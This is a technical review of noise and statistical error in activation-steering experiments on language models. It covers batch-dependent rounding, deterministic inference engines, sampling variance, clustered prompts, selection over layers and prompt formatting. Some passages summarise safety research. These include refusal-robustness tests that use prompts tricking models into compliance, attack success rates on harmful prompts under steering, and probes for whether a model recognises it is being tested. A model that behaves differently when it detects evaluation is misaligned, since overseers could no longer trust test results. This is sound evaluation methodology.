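Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, asked whether batching affects safety behaviour more than other behaviour. In the first of four linked studies, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters received the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero. The safety prompts included harmful requests, attempts to trick the model into complying, and questions that test for bias. The comparison prompts, meant to measure capability, covered knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Under automated scoring, 0.51 per cent of the safety labels changed, against 0.14 per cent of the capability labels.

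Most of this apparent fragility in refusals came from scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 of the candidate changes by hand and judged only 17 to be real changes in behaviour. In the rest, the model had typically worded a refusal differently and the new wording had changed the score. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent, close to the uncorrected figure for capability. The exact rate is uncertain because one person did all the checking. In a second study of 15 models, safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent, and the models whose text changed most under batching also had the most label changes.

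The direction of the changes was no more consistent. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In a third study, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards compliance, but the study detected no overall effect. It could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22 per cent of cases.

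In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by using vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, to rerun 55 prompts whose labels had changed before. With the standard kernels, 22 labels changed. When Kadadekar switched to batch-invariant kernels on the same GPU, no labels changed and the text was identical in all 55 cases. Kadadekar selected these prompts for their instability, so the rate of 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how common such changes are, but the comparison is good evidence that the order of addition caused them.

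For a steering experiment, the scorer's role in these label changes may matter more than how often they occur. When a small numerical change rewords a refusal, an unreliable scorer can label it differently even though it is still a refusal. Steering changes wording much more than rounding does, so the same scorer could produce many more false label changes under steering.

### Do steered and unsteered runs use the same arithmetic?

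Baseline and steered runs often don't use the same batch size unless the experimenter arranges it. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model, runs both versions side by side in the same batch and through the same kernels. Its code adds a table of vectors to a layer's output, with one row for each item in the batch, and a row of zeros leaves its item unsteered. Another batch size could still change the answers in both arms, but the arms always share the same batch size. A simpler precaution is to use the same settings in separate runs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran the original, fine-tuned and steered models with the same seed and a batch size of 2.

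The code that inserts the vector, called a hook, can change the arithmetic. *VERS* (2026) explains that vLLM stores the residual stream as two sets of numbers, and the hook has to edit their sum. A run without the hook may perform that addition at a different point and round it differently. A team that checks whether α = 0 reproduces the baseline should therefore compare outputs with the hook installed and with it removed. If they differ, the run with the hook at α = 0 is the better baseline. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that lets users set the steering strength for each request, which makes this baseline easy to run on the same server.

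Rounding also affects the steering vector. In bfloat16, adding a component smaller than about 0.2 per cent of the activation it joins has no effect, because the sum rounds back to the original number. This rounding error is negligible for a strong steering vector, but it can spoil a closely matched control. One test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) required a steering vector and its control to have equal lengths to within one part in 100,000, but after conversion to bfloat16 the lengths differed by about one part in 10,000. The researchers had fixed the tolerance in advance, so they called the test inconclusive, although the measured difference between the vector and its control was far too large for the mismatch in length to explain.

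*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which studied when Llama-3.3-70B asks a clarifying question instead of answering, comes closest to a direct measurement. The original answers came from a commercial server, but the steering experiment ran on a local copy of the model. To check that the two agreed, the researchers compared unsteered local answers with the server's answers to the same 50 prompts. A panel of LLM judges gave both answers the same label in 48 of the 50 pairs (96 per cent). When the panel judged a sample of 216 answers twice, it agreed with itself 96.3 per cent of the time, so the judges' inconsistency is enough to explain the two mismatches.

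As a control, the researchers in the same paper removed one random direction from the model's activations at all 80 layers. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction carries on average about 1/√8192, or 1.1 per cent, of an activation's length, which happens to be about the size of the disturbance Khatri measured when the batch size changed in bfloat16. Removing the direction changed the text of 86 answers across two sets of 50 prompts, but the label of only four. The weakest push in the steering test was 25 per cent of the typical activation length, and the strongest raised the rate of clarifying questions from 40 to 86 per cent. Rounding could not plausibly produce an effect that large.

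The comparison is only approximate, because one fixed direction differs from fresh rounding errors at every step. A direct test would run the steered and baseline arms at several batch sizes and count the changed labels in each, but none of these steering studies did that. A vector that moves a model from almost never expressing doubt to doing so half the time may leave many more answers close to a tie, and numerical noise would then change more labels in the steered arm than in the baseline.

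### Deterministic inference in vLLM and SGLang

Both of the main open-source engines now offer a deterministic mode, which is off by default. In vLLM it is a single setting, which *Batch Invariance* still describes as beta. An earlier version of *Batch Invariance* listed NVIDIA's H-series or B-series data-centre GPUs as a requirement, but the mode now runs on NVIDIA cards from the A100's generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel hardware. The developers list several dozen tested models, ranging in size from ERNIE-4.5-0.3B, with 0.3 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V3.

 

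The inference engine SGLang has had a deterministic mode since September 2025. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports a test of Qwen3-8B with prompts sent in batches of varying composition. One prompt gave up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode, while every prompt gave only one in deterministic mode. Deterministic mode was 34 per cent slower on average with the two fastest attention programs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also describes seeded sampling, which works above temperature zero and uses a default seed of 42.

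The setting may not work on a particular machine even when it is turned on. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested vLLM's first implementation and found that none of the small models tried was batch invariant. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* (monishver11) describes one of vLLM's own tests failing intermittently on L4 GPUs with the setting on. A team can check its own setup in minutes by sending the same prompts alone and in batches of several sizes, then comparing the outputs.

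Some methods save compute by rechecking only the tokens that numerical differences could easily change. *MarginGate* (2026) generates text with the fast kernels and repeats the calculation deterministically when the leading tokens are nearly tied. It rechecked 18.6 per cent of steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 49.5 per cent for a DeepSeek reasoning model, which has more near ties.

Adding a steering vector should not break batch invariance, because the hook adds each number separately and has no long sum to reorder. Removing a direction might break it, because the hook must first compute how much of the direction each activation contains. That computation is a sum over thousands of products, and the engine's batch-invariance setting may not cover a kernel that the experimenter supplies. The setting also doesn't cover teams that steer in ordinary PyTorch code. PyTorch's own deterministic option,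 which Khatri used, makes repeated runs agree at one batch size but not across batch sizes. Those teams can keep every batch the same shape, padding the last one if necessary, or use float32, which takes more memory and compute.

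## How much comes from sampling temperature and small evaluation sets?

With 50 or 100 prompts, chance can easily move a score by five percentage points or more, much more than rounding usually does. Some of this variation comes from which prompts are in the test set, and some from which answers the model sampled. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the second kind. Error bars based on repeated runs over the same prompts are therefore often too narrow, and greedy decoding can shrink them to zero.

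### Variation between prompts and within them

Suppose a team gives a model N prompts and samples K answers to each. Let x_i be the model's true rate of doubtful answers on prompt i, meaning the share of doubtful answers it would give if the team sampled forever. A single scored answer equals x_i plus a random deviation that averages zero. Averaging K answers divides the variance of that deviation by K but leaves x_i alone. Averaging over N independent prompts then divides both parts by N:

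Var(mean score) = σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(NK)

Here σ_b² is the variance of the true rates between prompts, and σ_w² is the variance of the answers to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* calls these data noise and prediction noise.

When each answer scores 0 or 1 and the overall rate is p, the variance between prompts and the variance from sampling answers add up to p(1 − p). With one answer to each of N prompts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N), regardless of how the variance is split between them. For 50 prompts and a rate of 50 per cent, that is √(0.25/50), or 7.1 percentage points. The difference between two such independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 10 points.

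How much extra answers help depends on how the variance splits between prompts (σ_b²) and within them (σ_w²). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an example where the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so σ_b² is 1/12 and σ_w² is 1/6. A second answer per prompt then cuts the variance of the mean by a third, and four answers cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because they don't reduce σ_b². With 200 model calls, the standard error would be 5.0 points for 50 prompts with four answers each and 3.5 points for 200 prompts with one answer each.

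New prompts are therefore a better use of computing time than extra answers, but someone has to write and check them. If adding a prompt takes c times as much effort as sampling an extra answer, the most efficient number of answers per prompt is about √(c·σ_w²/σ_b²). In the example, this is about four when c = 9.

Separating within-prompt variance (σ_w²) from between-prompt variance (σ_b²) requires at least two answers per prompt. With K answers per prompt, the estimate of σ_w² is the average of the variances for each prompt, calculated with K − 1 in the denominator. The estimate of σ_b² is the variance of the prompt averages minus σ_w²/K. In the example, treating ten answers to each of 50 prompts as 500 independent observations would give a standard error of 2.2 points, less than half the correct figure of 4.5.

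If the model answers with a single token, such as A or B, the team can avoid sampling by recording the token's probability. This gives x_i directly and removes the second term from the formula.

### Pairing the steered and unsteered runs

When both arms run on the same prompts, as in the doubt experiment, the tendencies they share cancel. The variance of the average difference is

[σ_b,A² + σ_b,B² − 2·Cov(x_A, x_B) + (σ_w,A² + σ_w,B²)/K] / N

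where A is the steered arm and B the baseline. The covariance involves only the true rates. The randomness of sampling is independent in the two arms, so pairing does nothing to reduce it.

The next table continues the example with 50 prompts. Its standard errors are in percentage points and are calculated with an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the true rates in the two arms.

| Answers per prompt in each arm | One score | Unpaired difference | Paired difference |
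|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| No limit | 4.1 | 5.8 | 4.1 |

With one answer per prompt, pairing hardly helps because sampling noise dominates. With many answers, it halves the variance. (*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a reduction of one third for this case, from 1/6 to 1/9, but its own figures lead to 1/12.)

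Real benchmarks show the same pattern. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports a standard error of about 6 points for an unpaired difference between two typical models. Pairing results by problem or averaging over several answers to each problem reduces it to 4, and doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2. In a paired comparison of two training checkpoints of one model on 500 coding tasks, the standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the standard error from sampling. A steered model and its baseline are also closely related, so extra answers may improve that comparison just as much. But a steering vector can have a strong effect on some prompts and none on others, and extra answers won't average out that variation.

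An experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the 5 per cent significance level if the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. In a paired design with the 50 prompts in the table, that is 26 points with one answer per prompt and 14 points with ten.

### What repeated runs leave out

Repeated greedy runs vary little or not at all, but the uncertainty from the choice of prompts remains. If half of 50 greedy answers are doubtful, the standard error is still 7.1 percentage points, because all the variance is between prompts.

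Greedy decoding can also change the quantity being measured. In another example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. The average score is 67 per cent with sampling but 75 per cent with greedy decoding, because greedy decoding always gets a question right if the chance of a correct answer under sampling is above one half.

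Repeating a sampled run measures the sampling noise but not the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) report intervals for both in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*. Their method, USteer, pushes activations towards states where the model is more confident of its next token. They tested it with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 1,221 commonsense questions. Across five seeds at each of four temperatures, the 95 per cent intervals were between ±0.2 and ±0.5 points, and they describe the gains of 2.0 to 3.3 points as statistically significant. When they used greedy decoding and resampled the questions instead, the interval around each score was ±2.8 points. They concede that these wider intervals rule out firm claims of significance.

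The narrow intervals support a claim about those 1,221 questions, and the wide ones are closer to what is needed for a claim about commonsense questions in general. But the wide intervals describe each score separately and ignore the pairing. The greedy gain was 3.1 points, or 38 questions. The paired standard error is √((f − d²)/N), where d is the difference, f is the share of questions whose result changed in either direction, and N is the number of questions. A 95 per cent interval would therefore exclude zero if fewer than about 30 per cent of the results changed. Liu and colleagues do not report that share.

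Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model towards short-term or long-term choices. They repeated part of their greedy-decoding experiment at temperature 0.8, with five answers to each of 100 prompts. Without steering, the model chose the long-term option 74.3 ± 1.8 per cent of the time. The error bar covers only the differences between the five runs.

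The two-level formula gives a rough estimate of the missing between-prompt variance. An error bar of ±1.8 points, or two standard errors, implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. With 100 prompts, σ_w² is then about 0.04. The total variance at this rate is 0.19, which leaves 0.15 between prompts. The error bar for a new set of prompts would therefore be about ±8 points. Steering shifted the choice rate by far more than that, so the main finding holds, but a five-point effect with the same reported error bars could be due to the choice of prompts.

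### How much do agents vary from run to run?

Agents take many steps to finish a task, and each step depends on the ones before it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this affects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and return the results) and tested each combination at temperature zero and at the model's recommended temperature. They ran each of the 12 setups ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

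The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Temperature zero didn't reduce the spread in any setup, and for Qwen3-32B with the simpler scaffold, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Temperature zero did delay the first difference between two runs. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first difference moved from the 5th token to the 56th, still very early in the attempt. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the text first differed at the 94th token. One run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the problem.

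Temperature also changed the average score. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 per cent of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4 per cent at temperature zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. A steering study that switched to greedy decoding to reduce noise could therefore end up with a much weaker agent and no less noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median spread between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures include only the variation between runs on the same 500 tasks. With the more elaborate scaffold at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 per cent of them, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the two-level formula, about half the variance of a single run's score comes from the choice of tasks. Averaging ten runs therefore reduces the standard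 error from 1.5 to 0.5 points for those 500 tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 points for similar software problems in general. With only 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation between runs would rise from 1.5 to 4.7 points.

### Prompts that come in groups

The formulas so far assume independent prompts. Many steering test sets break this assumption because researchers write a few scenarios and produce variants of each, often with a language model. If the model being tested handles one variant unusually, it will probably handle the others the same way.

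Survey statisticians describe this with the design effect. If each group contains V prompts and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ)

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the idea on GSM-Symbolic, which produces variants of school mathematics questions by changing the names and numbers in templates. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ρ at about 0.74, the simple formula predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of 2.8, but Qiu measured about 3.5. The measured growth was larger because the 100-template test uses a large share of all the templates that exist, so its score varies less than the formula assumes. When Qiu allowed for this, the prediction came within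 a few per cent. The usual 95 per cent interval stayed the same width throughout, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

Clustered standard errors are the usual remedy. For a paired steering experiment, the team takes each prompt's difference d_i, subtracts the average difference, adds up the results within each group, and then squares and adds the group totals:

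SE² = (1/N²) Σ_groups (Σ_i∈group (d_i − d̄))²

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that clustering tripled the standard error of a model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10 per cent on RACE-H, another reading test.

With very few groups, even this correction fails because the data contain little information about how groups differ. When Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole groups, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 85 per cent of the time with ten templates, 53 per cent with 40 coding tasks from two repositories, and never with 40 tasks from one. Qiu recommends estimating ρ from earlier results or from a pilot with at least 15 sources. The coding tasks had a ρ of only about 0.04, so researchers can't assume that a value from one benchmark applies to another. Qiu also warns against using a value from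 a different model.

For a steering effect, the relevant correlation is between the differences. It may be smaller than the correlation between the scores, but even a small correlation matters. If the 100 questions in the doubt experiment came from ten topics with ten questions each, and the effects within a topic had a correlation of 0.1, the standard uncertainty from the questions would rise from 5.2 to 7.2 points.

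### Intervals for small test sets

The usual 95 per cent interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the average of many independent values is roughly normally distributed, but the theorem doesn't specify how many values are enough. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with a known true success rate. With 100 questions, the interval contained that rate 92.5 per cent of the time. It did worse on smaller tests, and the bootstrap also performed poorly.

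Most of the trouble occurs near 0 and 100 per cent. If steering removes a behaviour completely and the team sees it in none of 50 answers, the estimated standard error is zero and the normal interval runs from 0 to 0. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p̂, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p̂ + z²/2N ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/4N²)] / (1 + z²/N)

When none of 50 prompts shows the behaviour, the 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7 per cent. A simple Bayesian interval that initially treats every rate as equally likely gives almost the same answer. At a true rate of 50 per cent, the choice of formula makes little difference, because the normal and Wilson intervals for 50 prompts both cover the true rate 93.5 per cent of the time. Strong steering vectors push rates towards 0 or 100 per cent, where the normal interval is unreliable, so this problem is more common in the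 steered arm than in the baseline.

In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) built steering vectors from the shape of the cloud that a model's activations form, and tested one on 104 harmful prompts. According to one automated judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 1.0 to 2.9 per cent, or from one prompt to three. The Wilson intervals are 0.2 to 5.2 per cent and 1.0 to 8.1 per cent. With a second judge, the measured rise was 18 percentage points, so most of the evidence that this vector changes behaviour comes from that judge.

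For paired yes-or-no results, an exact test uses only the prompts whose result changed. In the doubt experiment, 24 answers became doubtful and 6 became confident. If steering had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.14 per cent of the time. In the *Topological Steering* example, even if the two extra successes were the only changes, the same test would give a p-value of 0.5.

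Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals for paired and clustered data, using a model that includes the correlation between the two arms or the grouping of the questions. In their simulations, only these intervals had the right coverage at every size. The simulations favour Bayesian methods because they draw the true rates from the same distributions that the methods assume. When Bowyer and colleagues changed those distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the normal ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* instead recommends normal intervals and calls the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. The choice hardly matters with thousands of questions, but it matters more in steering experiments, many of which have only a hundred.

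### Does steering change the effect of temperature?

Temperature changes the size of a steering effect even when the vector changes the model's scores by the same amount. Suppose the model chooses between a doubtful token and a confident one. The doubtful token's score minus the confident token's is m, and steering adds δ to that difference. At temperature T, steering raises the probability of the doubtful token from σ(m/T) to σ((m + δ)/T), where σ is the function in the linear probe's formula. With m = −1 and δ = 0.8, the effect is 18 percentage points at temperature 1 and 28 at temperature 0.5. Under greedy decoding it is zero, because the confident token still has the higher score. With δ = 1.5, the doubtful token has the higher score, so the greedy effect is 100 points, compared with 35 at temperature 1.

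Over many prompts, these extremes partly average out. In Mráz and Shenk's experiment, the strongest steering towards short-term choices lowered the rate of long-term choices by 43 percentage points under greedy decoding and by 34 at temperature 0.8. Steering in the other direction raised it by 16 points under greedy decoding and by 17 at temperature 0.8, so the gap between the two steered conditions shrank from 59 to 51 points. These rates leave out answers that the software couldn't interpret, which at temperature 0.8 made up 2 per cent of answers in one steered condition and 12 per cent in the other. Part of the change may therefore come from the missing answers.

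Steering can also change how varied the output is. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, and a vector that lowers entropy has a similar effect to lowering the temperature. USteer is likely to do this because it steers the model toward confident predictions. The table shows Liu and colleagues' accuracy results beside the average number of different answers the model gave to each question across five runs.

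| Temperature | Accuracy unsteered (%) | Accuracy steered (%) | Different answers unsteered | Different answers steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50.4 | 53.6 | 1.52 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 50.2 | 52.2 | 1.86 | 1.68 |
| 0.8 | 47.8 | 50.4 | 2.15 | 1.96 |
| 1.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 | 2.37 | 2.20 |

At temperature 1, steering raised the average probability of the sampled tokens from 0.675 to 0.719. Lowering the temperature to 0.8 without steering gave nearly the same average, 0.718, and raised accuracy by 2.4 points. Lower entropy could therefore explain much of the 3.3-point gain from steering at temperature 1. It can't explain the gain at 0.2, where the steered model scored 53.6 per cent, because the unsteered model scored 50.9 per cent even with greedy decoding. Liu and colleagues also point out that lower temperatures shorten the answers, while steering slightly lengthens them.

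Other methods, including the one in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026), try to make output more varied, so steering can raise or lower entropy. A team can check for this by recording entropy in both arms and adding an unsteered run at the temperature that matches the steered arm's entropy. Testing several temperatures also helps catch steering strengths that break the model. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) used activation steering as a comparison method and considered only strengths that produced at least 120 valid samples at each of three temperatures.

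### Choosing the best layer and strength

Most steering papers report the best of many settings tried. Suppose a team tests 20 layers at eight strengths, or 160 settings, and steering has no effect at any of them, so that every measured effect is noise. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest effect will on average be about 2.7 standard errors above zero. With the doubt experiment's standard error of 5.2 points, that is 14 points. The chance that at least one setting shows a positive effect that passes the usual significance test is 98 per cent.

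In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers behave alike and every setting uses the same prompts and baseline run. If the errors of every pair of settings have a correlation of 0.5, the expected maximum falls to about 1.9 standard errors, or 10 points, which is still a large apparent effect when no setting has a real one.

Picking the best of several settings matters most when the reported gains are small. Liu and colleagues applied USteer to the lower, middle and upper layers of a model, tried nine strengths for each, and reported the best accuracy for each on 229 questions. The gains were one, two and two questions, which they present as evidence that the method works throughout the model. If steering changed the result at random on just 5 per cent of questions, the paired standard error would be 1.5 points, and the best of nine independent settings would gain 2.2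 points on average, or five questions, which is more than any of the reported gains.

Guérand and Nguyen tried 13 layers in each of six models and kept the layer where their vector most outperformed a standard vector at separating harmful from harmless prompts. They reported the improvement on the same held-out data they had used to choose the layer. This selection could by itself explain why all six improvements were positive, which they treat as proof that the method works across models. If each layer were equally likely to show a gain or a loss, independently of the others, the best of 13 would show a gain more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Five of the six improvements were between 0.001 and 0.018 on a score of about 2. The sixth, for Gemma 2, was 0.75 on a baseline of 0.5, which is much harder to attribute to selection.

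The cleanest solution is to choose the setting on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. The second measurement tests only one setting, so it has no selection bias to correct. Fresh answers to the original prompts aren't enough, because the setting may have been chosen because it happened to suit those prompts. If the prompts come in groups, each group has to go entirely into one set or the other. Splitting an existing set of 100 prompts in half would raise the uncertainty in the doubt experiment from 5.2 to 7.4 points, so writing new prompts for the confirmation is better if possible.

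If the team has no new prompts, it can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of settings, so 160 settings lower it from 0.05 to about 0.0003. The 18-point effect in the doubt experiment has an exact p-value of 0.0014. That is strong evidence if the team fixed layer 14 and α = 2 in advance, but it doesn't meet the corrected threshold if the team chose that setting as the best of 160.

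Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the settings are correlated, but a bootstrap can account for the correlation. The team resamples the prompts, keeping the results of all 160 settings for each prompt together. It recalculates every effect, subtracts the effect originally observed for that setting, and records the largest remainder. After several thousand repetitions, the 95th percentile of these remainders is the size the best effect must exceed to stand out from chance. Neither correction removes the upward bias in the winning effect's size, so the team still needs held-out prompts to estimate it accurately.

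Trying fewer settings reduces both selection bias and computation. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) ranks layers by d′, a measure of how far apart two groups of activations lie relative to their spread, and steers only at the top-ranked ones. Steering at three layers took 15 runs instead of the 110 in a full search. It recovered a median of 90 to 100 per cent of the best layer's improvement, depending on how the vectors were trained. Some cases did much worse, including three behaviours in Qwen under one kind of training. If steering had no true effect and errors were independent, the best of 15 runs would on average be 1.7 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.5 for the best of 110.

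## How much does prompt formatting matter?

Changing only a prompt's format can move a benchmark score by anywhere from about one percentage point to 76. Much of that variation seems to come from how researchers score the answers. Many steering experiments compare the probabilities of answer letters, the kind of scoring most sensitive to format. The format of the prompts used to build a steering vector or probe also affects its direction.

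### Why the estimates disagree

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested models of the time on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, changing only features such as capital letters, spaces, separators and the numbering of answer options. Each prompt included one or more worked examples. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by as much as 76 points between equivalent formats. Messing found far less variation. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompt wordings, and rewording explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variance on a safety benchmark.

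Part of the contrast comes from comparing an extreme with a typical value. Sclar and colleagues' median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The gap also grows with the number of formats tried. The difference between the highest and lowest values averages about 3.1 standard deviations for ten draws from a normal distribution and about 2.1 for four. A gap of 7.5 points over ten formats corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, and Messing's gap of 1.4 points over four wordings to about 0.7. This conversion is rough, because a few formats can fail badly while the rest agree, but a typical difference of three or four times is much easier to explain than one of fifty.

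The two studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Sclar and colleagues kept the wording and changed the layout, including the labels on the answer options. Messing changed the wording but kept the answer format fixed, because a new format can alter how software reads the answers or what the test measures. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that rewording the answer options changes multiple-choice scores, even for frontier models. Messing also cites a finding that meaning-preserving changes explain nearly half of the variance in performance, although *Brittlebench* (2026) describes its estimate of the prompt's contribution as an upper bound.

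The best-supported explanation is the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the answer labels and the way the prompt requested a response. They scored the multiple-choice tests in two ways. The traditional method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. In the alternative, the model writes an answer and an LLM judge compares it with the correct one.

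On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma-2's accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 2.4, so 1.7 seems likelier.) The average correlation between the templates' rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. A model that would naturally write "The answer is B" may give the bare letter B little probability as its next token, and the layout can then affect which letter scores highest.

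Stable scoring doesn't require a judge. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues' rule-based scorer, which recognises equivalent expressions, was about as stable as the judge. The prompt's influence also depends on what the researcher scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in originality but only 4 per cent of the variance in the quantity of output.

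These results are evidence against the idea that newer models are simply less sensitive to formatting. Gemma-2, released a year after LLaMA-2, looks either very sensitive or hardly sensitive depending on the scoring method. Sclar and colleagues ranked the answer options by probability, the method Hua and colleagues blame, and found even larger gaps when they required the written answer to match exactly. Sensitivity still depends partly on the model. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) found sharp differences among four instruction-tuned models tested with five output formats. Separating the effect of age from that of scoring would require rerunning Sclar and colleagues' models with a judge.

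Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, the figure was 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues treat these results as evidence of stability. That is fair for average accuracy, because most of the changes cancel, but less fair for a claim about which questions a steering vector affects.

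Using a judge also adds another prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges with two wordings of the same judging instruction. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself on an identical prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the effect of a prompting strategy varied so much between judges that its average effect is a poor guide to its effect with any one judge.

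These figures describe single scores. A steering experiment compares two arms, so any effect a template has equally on both cancels out. But two models can respond differently to the same template. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14 per cent of the time. A steered model is much more similar to its baseline than those two models are to each other, so more of the variation should cancel out, but a team can only measure how much by running both arms in several templates.

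### Prompts that build the direction

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. In the usual type, each question ends with an answer, and the researcher records activations at the answer token. Other types leave the answer out and use an instruction or five worked examples to push the model towards or away from the behaviour. The rest combine these methods. Braun and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 multiple-choice datasets, each covering one behaviour, with 250 training samples and 500 evaluation samples for every combination of dataset and prompt type. They used the same test format throughout.

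Every prompt type had a positive effect on average, and none was clearly the best. But 29 to 43 per cent of samples, depending on the prompt type, moved the wrong way. A vector with no systematic effect would move about half the wrong way. These figures include very small shifts, and a shift doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. The share of samples that moved the wrong way varied much more between behaviours, from 3 to 50 per cent.

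Vectors from different prompt types pointed in quite different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Resampling the training data within one prompt type hardly changed the vector. One likely reason for the difference between types is that activations before the answer reflect the choice of an answer, while activations at the answer token reflect preparation for whatever comes next.

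The team in the doubt experiment could therefore rebuild its vector from another type of prompt and get a similar average effect, even though the new vector is nearly perpendicular to the original. The choice of prompt type may add little uncertainty to a claim about the size of the average effect, but it is a serious problem for a claim that the team has found the model's doubt direction. Braun and colleagues tested only one model and multiple-choice questions, so the similar average effects may not carry over to free text.

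Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found the same dependence in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The usual method computes a probe direction by subtracting the average activation on prompts that describe ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, paired them in all 36 ways and placed identical task text inside each. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs.

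Researchers have used such probes to study whether larger models are better at recognising tests. They score each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, and report the largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. Noël correlated this score with model size across four Qwen2.5 models. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs of test and ordinary framings and negative for 15. One test framing gave +0.94 when paired with a description of an agent halfway through a job and −0.82 when paired with a description of a private chat. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range Noël found.

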